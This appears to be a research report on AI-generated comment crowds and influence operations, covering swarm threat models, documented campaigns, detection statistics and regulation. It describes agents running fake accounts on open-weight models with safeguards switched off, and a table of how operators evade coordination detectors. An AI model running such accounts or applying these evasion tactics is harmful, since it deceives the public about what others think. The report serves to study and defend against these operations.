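The experiment in *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) comes closest to using a generated crowd. It placed 122 people on a mock platform for ten minutes with 30 agents discussing universal basic income. The agents were either moderate or polarised, and the feed favoured one side, the other or neither. A companion paper, *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), reports that polarised exchanges made participants more emotional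 and more conscious of belonging to a group.

By contrast, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) found in early results that networks with equal numbers of people and agents ended up less polarised than networks of people alone. The two findings are compatible, because the agents in the first case had instructions to be polarised. A generated crowd can probably calm or inflame a discussion, depending on what its operator wants.

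None of these experiments both puts many generated reactions under real news and follows readers for weeks. An experiment that did so could also separate the effect of the number of reactions from the effect of the arguments in them. Researchers would show the same story about the fare rise in four versions, each with the same few neutral comments.

| Version | Comments against the fare rise | What it adds to the version above |
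|---|---|---|
| A | None | – |
| B | One comment that gives two reasons | One person's argument |
| C | Ten comments that repeat the two reasons, all from one account | Repetition |
| D | The same ten comments, from ten accounts | The apparent number of people |

Versions C and D contain the same text, so any difference in their effect must come from the names. But an account with ten similar comments looks obsessive, which might put readers off. The researchers could therefore add a fifth version with ten names and a notice that one company runs all the accounts. If it had the same effect as version D, readers could be influenced without believing that the comments came from ten separate people.

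Afterwards the researchers would ask readers whether they think the fare rise is fair and, separately, what share of passengers they think oppose it. Pohl and colleagues also asked participants for both their own position and their judgment of the general public's. The site would also record actions such as voting, sharing or signing a petition. If version D raised readers' estimates of public opposition by ten points compared with C but left their own opinions unchanged, the crowd would have misled them only about what other people think.

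To test whether effects last or add up, the experiment would have readers use the site for several weeks, show each person the same version under many stories, and question them again a month later. Readers could agree in advance to see some invented comments, just as participants in the study by Proma and colleagues agreed that they might meet a bot. The warning might make them more suspicious than ordinary readers, so the experiment could underestimate the effect.

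The experiment would also have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, it would need about 2 × (2.8/*d*)² readers per version. That is about 1,570 readers for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 13,600 for a difference as small as the effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot. The study that used a mock platform with 30 agents had about 20 people in each of its six conditions.

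## Predicted and observed use in influence operations

Governments and companies have been posting generated comments in real discussions since at least 2024. Most of the comments investigators have traced got few views and hardly any replies. Nobody has yet measured how a large crowd of generated commenters affects news readers over several weeks. Some researchers expect campaigns that use generated comments to become more effective once AI agents run the accounts. In September 2026, US officials described several campaigns in which agents apparently ran the accounts.

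### The argument about swarms

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 other researchers predict that swarms of agents could manufacture the appearance of public agreement. By a malicious swarm they mean a set of agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Their argument rests on four premises:

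1. Language models can write as many different users, each with a consistent identity.
2. Agents playing these users can coordinate, and can change their approach according to what gets a response.
3. Readers judge what the public thinks partly by how many people seem to hold a view.
4. Platforms miss many of the accounts, because detectors mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

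If all four hold, a single operator could make one opinion look popular in many separate communities, and people who tend to follow the views of those around them might adopt it. Schroeder and his co-authors call these harms "conditional claims". They think the harms are most likely on platforms that reward engagement and coordinated messaging and do little to establish who is speaking.

People have a good reason to pay attention to numbers, since many independent judgements are usually better than one. Copied judgements add much less. If *n* people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as informative as averaging

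*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred passengers who each made up their own mind about the fare rise count as 100. If they influenced one another a little, so that ρ is 0.1, they count as about nine. A hundred accounts that all express one operator's view count as one, but a reader who takes them for separate passengers will give them far more weight.

In 2016 the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter with human staff. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the views of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The swarm paper uses this case to show how cost and slow human labour limited older operations, and predicts that agents will remove those limits. But if most people missed the content because they had no reason to follow the accounts, producing more of it would mainly reach the same 1 percent.

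### Botnets, personas and swarms

Many campaigns that use AI are not swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper about the risks in Africa, distinguishes swarms from two simpler kinds of campaign. In a botnet, automated accounts are coordinated but don't adapt, and they repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule. In the other kind, people still make the decisions but use a language model to run many invented personas. Readers may be unable to tell this kind from a swarm.

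The paper arranges AI-enabled campaigns on a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages | Run the accounts and the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains different identities that push the same line | Direct most of what the personas do |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinates accounts | Supervise less |
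| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | Provide little continuous direction |

The fourth level is speculative. Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and models to come first, with people providing local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust, and models producing content in volume and translating it.

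Language is one reason to expect mixed teams. Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so an invented persona's posts may contain mistakes that a local reader notices. But automated moderation is also weaker in these languages, and an operator can hire local people to correct the text. Schroeder and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a language is safe because models handle it badly.

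### Generated comments in real campaigns

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations and publishes what it finds. It rates each operation from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads but not whether it persuades anyone. Category 1 activity stays on one platform and Category 2 activity covers several, but in neither do real people spread the content. In Category 3, there are some signs that the content reached authentic audiences. Higher categories indicate wider spread, for example through news outlets or public figures.

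OpenAI's June 2025 threat report described two campaigns that relied on short comments. In one, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, operators in China posted generated comments on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. They often wrote both a post and the replies to it, so that the post seemed to have started a discussion. In the other, accounts linked to a marketing company in the Philippines produced comments for TikTok and Facebook that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and criticised the vice-president. OpenAI said the operations in the report had mostly not reached large audiences of real people.

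A campaign from 2026 comes closer to a synthetic audience reacting to news. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. The operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and generated short comments and images about data centres raising household electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to real news stories about electricity prices. OpenAI, which calls the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon", found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

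Many Americans were already worried about their bills, so the operators only had to invent people to express that opinion. OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it depends on data centres and was itself a target of a related network. That is a reason to be careful with its view of why the campaign matters. There is less reason to doubt its finding that hardly anyone responded, because that finding makes the threat look smaller.

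The same report covers a second group, "Tech and Tariffs", which asked for batches of short, colloquial comments and political cartoons criticising American trade policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a discussion. OpenAI rated this activity Category 1. An Iranian operation, STORM-2035, did no better in 2025. OpenAI reported that its typical posts, from accounts posing as Latinos, got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

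Other operators used comments to promote an organization. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The group generated posts for five platforms, some for accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary users. It also generated replies to real people's posts on the newsletter platform Substack, usually with a request to follow the institute.

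In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign called "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators generated batches of English and Persian comments that attracted few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators but thought the campaign looked like the work of a company for hire.

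| Campaign | Apparent origin | Generated material | Where it appeared | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 | Iran | Posts by supposed Latinos | X | 150–350 views per post |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Private company in China | Comments and images about electricity bills | Mainly X | Little or no engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Comments and cartoons about US policy | X | Category 1 |
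| Burke Institute | Russia | Posts and replies promoting the institute | Five platforms | Few views, low Category 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Iran | Comments in English and Persian | Social media | Category 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Iran | Polished articles and pitches to editors | About a dozen outlets | Category 4 |

These campaigns belong on the first two levels of the ladder. People chose the subjects, asked for the text and used the accounts, although the Data Center Bandwagon operators also asked for code to automate some of the work.

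### Campaigns that agents may have run

The best evidence for higher levels comes from a *New York Times* investigation of September 2026, which a news site reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper about campaigns by China, Iran and two Israeli companies. The operators had downloaded Chinese open-weight models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post about politics. The officials described the campaigns as crude, but said they were among the first in which agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage.

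Most of these sources were anonymous, and where other accounts exist, they differ on how much the agents did. One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But according to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them over to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments weren't very successful. Sellek called the project defensive research into how people could misuse such models.

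IntelEye has an obvious interest in making the project sound harmless. But even by its own description, agents controlled about 1,000 accounts and commented on real people's posts during an election campaign. Like the users of r/changemyview in the Zurich experiment, those people had no way of knowing that they were part of a test.

The Iranian case looks less autonomous in other reporting. The *Times* described accounts created by agents that posed as Americans in big cities and had nearly 80,000 followers. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a network of 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts that is probably the same one. It had about 79,400 followers and used similar American personas. Meta told Axios that the operators had used AI to create some of the content, including memes, which would put the campaign on the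 first or second level of the ladder. The officials may have known of automation that Meta didn't mention, or the *Times*' general description of the campaigns may not fit this one well.

These reports don't necessarily contradict Schroeder and colleagues, who asked about fully autonomous swarms at scale. Agents that open accounts and write posts have automated the work of a troll farm. To reach the third level, they would also have to notice which messages got a response and change their approach. The published descriptions contain little about whether they do this.

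### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is largely true of short comments. People are only slightly better than chance at recognising generated threads, and the Iranian journalists' articles got past editors. The premise is less certain for thousands of simulated users at once, because comments from one model become repetitive as their number grows.

The evidence for the second premise is incomplete. Agents can apparently run accounts, but nobody has publicly shown that a group of them improved a real campaign by learning from its results. Experiments support the third premise, although comments change readers' impressions of what others think more reliably than they change readers' own opinions.

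The fourth premise is hard to test because nobody can count the accounts that platforms miss. Some accounts last for months. The Iranian network that the *Times* described was active throughout the first half of 2026, and the Zurich researchers' accounts posted for about four months. But X suspended all the accounts that OpenAI had traced in one cluster of the Tech and Tariffs network, apparently without OpenAI's help.

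Accounts also have their own suppliers. Meta says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan and then left unused. Unused accounts give a platform no behaviour to analyse. Meta thinks one group was probably making the accounts for others to use. The accounts were meant for scams, but IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts suggests that people who want to post comments can also buy them in bulk.

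### Why the posting account matters so much

Bogus Bylines is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of text and distribution, because the same operators used ChatGPT for both comments and articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives a rating of Category 2 for the comments and Category 4 for the articles. The comments came from unknown accounts, while the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers.

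An article differs from a comment in other ways, so this one case proves little. But OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said early on that AI could produce more text and better translations but couldn't put the text in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

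A campaign can make up for some of this by posting more. If 1 percent of an outlet's two million followers see a planted article, it reaches 20,000 people. A campaign whose posts get 250 views each, like those of STORM-2035, would need 80 posts to get 20,000 views, and a model can write those in minutes. But many of the views may come from the same few people or from the campaign's own accounts. The article's readers also chose to follow the outlet, whereas the posts come from strangers.

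Follower counts can also be misleading. Meta estimated that the Iranian network with 79,400 followers had only "moderate" reach, and the network failed to persuade any of the politicians or news outlets it contacted to work with it. The Record describes an earlier Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages on Meta's platforms. Its Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers but got minimal engagement from real users.

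Good text can sometimes get an influence operation into better outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, argues in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and wasn't just a shortcut. Linvill thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. The quality of the text can therefore matter even though generated comments have low reach, and it matters most where somebody, such as an editor, decides whether to pass the text on to an audience.

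### Campaigns that nobody has caught

All these findings come from campaigns that somebody discovered, and the undiscovered ones may be better. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are skilful. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the skilful ones, they will report on 40 clumsy campaigns and two skilful ones. Readers of those reports would conclude that fewer than 5 percent of campaigns are skilful, when the true figure is 20 percent.

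A model provider also sees only its own users. If an operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider can read the prompts or close the account. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for influence operations, which it had described in February, emphasises locally run Chinese models. Its reports may therefore reflect operators careless enough to use ChatGPT more than the field as a whole.

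The opposite bias is also possible, because a campaign that spreads widely attracts journalists and investigators. OpenAI has rated only one operation Category 5, a Russian one it calls "Dark Clark". Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and Linvill thinks this helped OpenAI catch them. Operators' own claims are poor evidence of success, since in these reports they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

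An abusive comment that only ten people see may still achieve its purpose if one of them is the target. The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks. The person behind the February strategy, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, also tried to harass dissidents (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026, under "Cyber Special Operations"). The swarm paper warns that large numbers of agents could drive such people out of public life before anyone realized the abuse was artificial.

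Some material may be intended for software rather than people. The swarm paper cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The likely audience is the software that collects training text for language models. View counts would not measure any such effect, which would appear later in what chatbots tell their users. Suspicion of influence operations can also do damage if people start dismissing real opponents as bots.

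*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly distinguishes making propaganda from changing minds. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether such campaigns influence public opinion is still unknown. Most of the campaigns described here reached few people, which makes a large effect on opinion unlikely, but high reach wouldn't prove such an effect. A Category 5 rating means that a story spread widely, and OpenAI gave Dark Clark that rating largely because a politician had responded.

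### False evidence without a comment section

Operators can mislead people who never read their fake comments by publishing an article that presents the comments as a real public reaction. In Sneer Review, the operators generated critical comments about a Taiwanese video game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then generated an article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash.

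The Burke Institute faked expertise rather than crowds. It published an index of national sovereignty that portrayed Russia favourably, alongside research by apparently distinguished scholars. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies, some of them under the wrong person's name. Most of this required no AI. The articles on the site didn't come from OpenAI's models, and the generated posts only advertised the site.

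Dark Clark shows how a fabrication can produce genuine reactions. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile for his movement's killing of Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who said they supported Bandera from entering the country. Because the politician's anger was real, analyzing the wording of reactions like this one could not reveal the deception behind them.

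A fabricated opinion poll would be an even more direct way to misstate what people think, and simulated surveys make one easier to disguise. Suppose the railway's press office asks 2,000 agents about the fare rise and announces that 58 percent of passengers accept it. Readers can decide how much to trust the result if the office calls it a simulation, but calling it a survey passes the agents off as real passengers. This deception requires no fake social media accounts. A forger could make up the 58 percent without any agents, but the agents would add thousands of individual answers, with breakdowns by age and income, that could make the forgery look sound to a journalist who asked for the data.

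Pew found that simulated samples exaggerated differences between groups, which might reveal that such a poll was simulated. But someone would have to ask for the detailed results and compare them with a real survey, which may not exist for a new story.

### Testing propaganda in private

A propagandist could also privately test several messages on a synthetic audience and publish the one that does best. The public would never see the generated replies, so only the published message could deceive people.

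None of the investigations described above reports a rehearsal of this kind. The closest example is a plan that the Data Center Bandwagon operators uploaded to ChatGPT. The plan recommended "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences" on Facebook, which appears to mean showing material to real users and measuring their response. The swarm paper's prediction that agents could run millions of small experiments also concerns real users.

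In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy that concern profiles of American politicians and a system for producing tailored propaganda. GoLaxy disputed this account of its work. The documents suggest that some of the components for rehearsing an influence operation on simulated people exist. Someone could turn such profiles into personas, but tailoring a message to a person is different from simulating that person's reply.

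The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody does this. Posted comments leave traces on a platform, whereas a private simulation on an open-weight model leaves none that outsiders can see. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that propagandists do or don't rehearse in this way, and that investigators would have found out about 5 percent of the time if they did. Finding nothing should then lower the estimate only from 50 percent to

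(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

It is unclear whether rehearsing messages on simulated readers would help a propagandist. The simulated readers would have the same faults as anyone else's, including poor forecasts for new stories. They might still rank messages correctly, as in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiment, and a rough ranking may be enough for an operator who posts under false names and so loses little when a message fails. But because failure matters so little, such an operator can instead post every version and see which one real people respond to.

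## Detection, rules and safer research practice

Checking comments one at a time is a poor way to find fabricated reactions, because people write most comments. Suppose that 1 percent of comments are generated and that a detector correctly classifies 80 percent of both generated and human comments, which is about as well as trained classifiers do against replies designed to look human. Out of 10,000 comments, it would flag 80 of the 100 generated ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 4 percent of the flagged comments would be generated. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human comments, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

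Nobody knows what share of comments are AI-generated, but 1 percent is a reasonable guess for a political discussion. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025) classed 1.4 percent of texts about the 2024 US presidential election as AI-generated. But if the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts, those errors would make up about 70 percent of all flagged texts.

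Much higher figures also circulate. Mangla and Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, report that a tool from their company GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, has flagged over 18 percent of the social media posts it has scanned since mid-July, and 42 percent of those on LinkedIn. If a detector flags a share *f* of all posts, catches a share *s* of the generated ones and wrongly flags a share *a* of the human ones, the true share of generated posts is

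(*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

When a detection tool flags 18 percent of posts and catches 90 percent of generated ones, the true share of generated posts is about 19 percent if the tool wrongly flags 1 percent of human posts, but only 10 percent if it wrongly flags 10 percent. The scanned posts may also not be typical of social media. And a generated post isn't necessarily fake, since a real person may have used a chatbot to tidy up a true post about a new job.

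### From comments to accounts

A platform can look at an account's whole output instead of one comment. Suppose it flags an account only if the detector flags at least 14 of its last 20 posts. If the detector flags each post with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it flags the account is

Σ C(20, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 14 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts out of 20. For a generated account *q* is 0.8, and the chance is about 91 percent. For a human account *q* is 0.2, and the chance is about two in a million. Among a million accounts, 10,000 of them generated, the platform would catch about 9,130 and wrongly flag two people.

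In practice, a detector's errors on one person's comments aren't independent. Someone who writes stiff, tidy sentences today will probably write them tomorrow, and the detector will probably make the same mistake again. Suppose that 2 percent of people write in a style that triggers the detector 80 percent of the time, and that everyone else triggers it slightly less than 19 percent of the time. The detector still wrongly flags 20 percent of human comments on average, so testing it on single comments would not reveal the problem. But the platform would now flag about 18,000 real people, instead of the two expected if errors were independent, and they would make up two-thirds of all flagged accounts.

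A developer can discover this problem only by testing the rule on the full posting histories of accounts known to be run by humans. Posts from before 2020 would be a good source, although writing habits have changed since then.

The same uncertainty affects the finding, also from the study of the 2024 election, that about 3 percent of the accounts spreading AI-generated text were responsible for 80 percent of it. If those accounts belong to operators, a platform could remove most of the material by investigating relatively few users. But a small group of people whose ordinary writing the detector mistakes for AI-generated text would produce a similar pattern.

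### Finding a campaign

Even a weak detector can show that something unusual is happening, though not which comments are responsible. Suppose a news site gets 1,000 human comments an hour and the detector wrongly flags about 200 of them, give or take 25. An operator then posts 100 generated comments in one hour. The detector flags about 280 of the 1,100 comments, when it should flag about 220 if people had written them all. Chance would almost never produce a gap of 60. If the operator posts only ten comments an hour, the gap is six, which is too small to notice among the usual hourly variation.

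In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) tested several classifiers and could detect campaigns despite the classifiers' limited reliability, as long as an operator spread a large amount of generated content at the same time.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in November, combines more of these clues. Grimme mixed messages written by a GPT model into streams of real posts, so it was known which messages were machine-written. The best detector tested on single messages was based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that researchers often use for classification. The method then combines the detector's results by time, user and topic. In the controlled test, it recovered clear patterns of small campaigns.

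Grimme then applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, time periods and emerging topics. This result is less certain than the first because real posts have no reliable labels showing which ones a model wrote. A growing share of flagged posts would be good evidence of a real increase if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, but that rate may have changed, for example if more supporters copied polished campaign slogans as election day approached. Real supporters also post about the same subject at the same time, so coordination alone doesn't prove that an account is fake.

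Quiet campaigns are the hard ones to detect, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) show in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, mostly about war and geopolitics, and added invented channels to a copy of the data. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. They then tested how well different signals separated the invented channels from the real ones. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented channel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

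| Signal | Campaign it detects | AUC | How an operator can avoid it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels copy one post | Perfect | Have a model reword each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting time | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | All posts carry the same link | Perfect | Leave out the link | Uninformative |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | Post one vague rumour a day | 0.87–0.94 |

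An operator can reword posts, spread them out and drop the link with almost no effort, but comparing the posts' meaning is much harder to evade. This method detected every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 for the quiet campaigns does not reflect the base rate, since real channels far outnumbered campaign channels. When the researchers ranked all channels by suspicion, the ten most suspicious included at most one of the ten campaign channels on average. To catch eight of the ten in the hardest version, the detector also had to flag 16.6 percent of the 195 real channels, or about 32 false alarms.

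Synthetic audiences let researchers test such detectors knowing which agents belong to the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried this with a simulated version of the Telegram channels, but every detector failed. All the agents ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, so they wrote nearly identical posts. By the researchers' measure, a typical simulated channel looked about 40 times more coordinated than a typical real one, before anyone added a campaign. Grimme's controlled test avoided this problem by using real posts as the background. Real discussions may also become more uniform as more people use language models to write their posts, which would make campaigns harder to find.

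### When the detector flags a real person

Wrongly flagging a comment as fake can silence someone with a real complaint. If a railway company's critics all write about the same cancelled train on the same morning, in similar words, they may look like a coordinated campaign. Removing their comments would make the public seem calmer than it is, which is what a propagandist for the company would want. Flagged passengers would also have trouble appealing, because few people can prove that they wrote a two-sentence comment themselves.

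Detection errors can fall mostly on particular groups. In the hardest Telegram test, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on similar wording did the reverse in the first weeks of the 2025 war between Iran and Israel, wrongly flagging five of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels, their exact error rates mean little. Neither detector used political views as a signal. Both mostly flagged channels that relay the same sources, which some political communities do more than others.

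In the simulated channels, the detector also mistook several agents for members of the campaign after they saw its story and repeated it in their own posts. A real person deceived by a campaign would start to resemble it too, even though they are not misleading anyone about who they are.

How much a false flag matters depends on what the platform does next. A platform that bans flagged accounts automatically needs a far more reliable detector than one that sends them to a reviewer. Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using any of the detectors they tested without human review. Delay also does harm. *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 75 percent of a network that the researchers had linked to the 2024 US election was still active after some of its accounts had been suspended.

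### Proving that there is a person behind an account

Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are real people. An identity check ties an account to a name, while a personhood check confirms only that one real person holds the account. A well-designed personhood check can do this without revealing who that person is.

Identity checks are dangerous for people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as a dissident or a train driver who wants to comment on their employer's safety record. Even if the platform doesn't publish the names, a government can demand them or a hacker can steal them. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities in 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012 for restricting free expression.

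Personhood checks carry less of this risk, but people may not trust them, and they exclude anyone without the required document or device. They also show only that a person holds the account, not that the person wrote the comment. Operators can already buy accounts in bulk, as IntelEye did, and a market in verified accounts would probably develop too. The checks would still make a fake crowd more expensive, because an operator would need a different person for every account.

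In *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, Voinea et al. (2026) argue that political messages should have a verifiable origin and someone responsible for them. They are writing about virtual reality, where AI characters could form "synthetic majorities", but the proposal applies just as well to comment sections. It protects anonymous speakers only if they can prove they are human without revealing who they are. A reasonable compromise is to make checks optional and show readers which accounts have passed one, although unverified speakers would then lose some credibility.

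### What the law covers

No major law in the European Union or the United States bans fake opinions as such. Existing rules cover certain technologies, platforms or purposes, so whether they apply to an unpaid political comment depends on who posts it and why.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | Unpaid political comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Marking and disclosure of AI output | Partly, since the text needs a hidden mark but a private user need not disclose it |
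| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms, February 2024 for others | How platforms handle content, complaints and risks | Yes, but the duties fall on the platform |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews | October 2024 | Fake reviews, testimonials and signs of popularity | Generally no |
| California's bot disclosure law | July 2019 | Undisclosed bots that aim to sell something or influence a vote | Only from automated accounts and only about an election |

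Article 50 is the newest of these. According to the European Commission, companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with one, and add machine-readable marks to generated content. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed part of the timetable. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That deadline has also passed. FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,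 and notes that older content needs no label.

The article has large gaps in how it covers comments. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who has a chatbot write angry comments about a minister needn't disclose it. A company that runs a hundred invented passengers is a deployer, but it could argue that their comments express opinions and aren't text "published to inform the public", as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* puts it. It could also have an employee approve each comment and take responsibility for it. An agent that replies to people in a thread falls more clearly under the rule on direct interaction. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these questions in July, but they apply only once it has formally adopted them in all languages (European Commission, 2026).

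The hidden marks don't help much either. A mark in plain text is usually a watermark, a slight preference for certain words that software can detect in a long passage. A ten-word comment is too short to show the preference, and rewording removes it. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off.

The Digital Services Act covers political comments more directly, but it regulates platforms rather than the people who post, and it doesn't make fake political opinions illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The Act also helps people whom a detector has wrongly flagged, because a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must usually give its reasons and let the user appeal.

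The Federal Trade Commission's rule bans fake consumer reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones. It also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes, shares or comments that misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. The railway could break the rule if it invented satisfied passengers to praise its service, but a political party that invented passengers to defend the minister who approved the fares probably wouldn't. The rule could still affect political campaigns indirectly, because it covers anyone who knowingly sells fake likes that businesses can use, and those sellers may also supply campaigns.

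California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. An operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't cover a person who pastes generated comments into a normal account. It also doesn't cover comments that inflame a dispute about rail fares but aren't meant to influence an election.

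American lawmakers have limited room to go further, because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including anonymous speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring bots to disclose that they are bots is easier to defend than one requiring people to identify themselves, but platforms often can't tell bots from people.

### Platforms and model providers

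Companies' own rules cover more than these laws, including unpaid political comments, because the rules don't depend on a purchase or an election. Meta bans networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, whether or not their posts are true, and X requires automated accounts to identify themselves. Enforcement is uneven, though. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Studie*, reports on an investigation that found large gaps in how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated content, and warns readers not to treat a missing label as proof that something is real.

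Model providers can act earlier because they see the requests. OpenAI, for example, closes accounts behind influence operations. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 forbids fake online engagement and presenting the model's output as human-written. But Meta can't monitor downloaded copies, so such a rule mainly guides honest users and gives the provider grounds for legal action if someone else discovers the misuse.

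### Running a simulation safely

Researchers can avoid most of the risk to the public by keeping generated replies off live platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted their campaigns into a stored copy of Telegram data without posting anything. They also made up the organisations and rumours, and used web addresses from a range that nobody can register, so a leaked post couldn't defame anyone or lead readers to a real site. This works for studying detection, which depends on signs of coordination, whether or not the claims are true. Studying persuasion requires human readers, but they can consent to take part on a mock platform. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had not consented.

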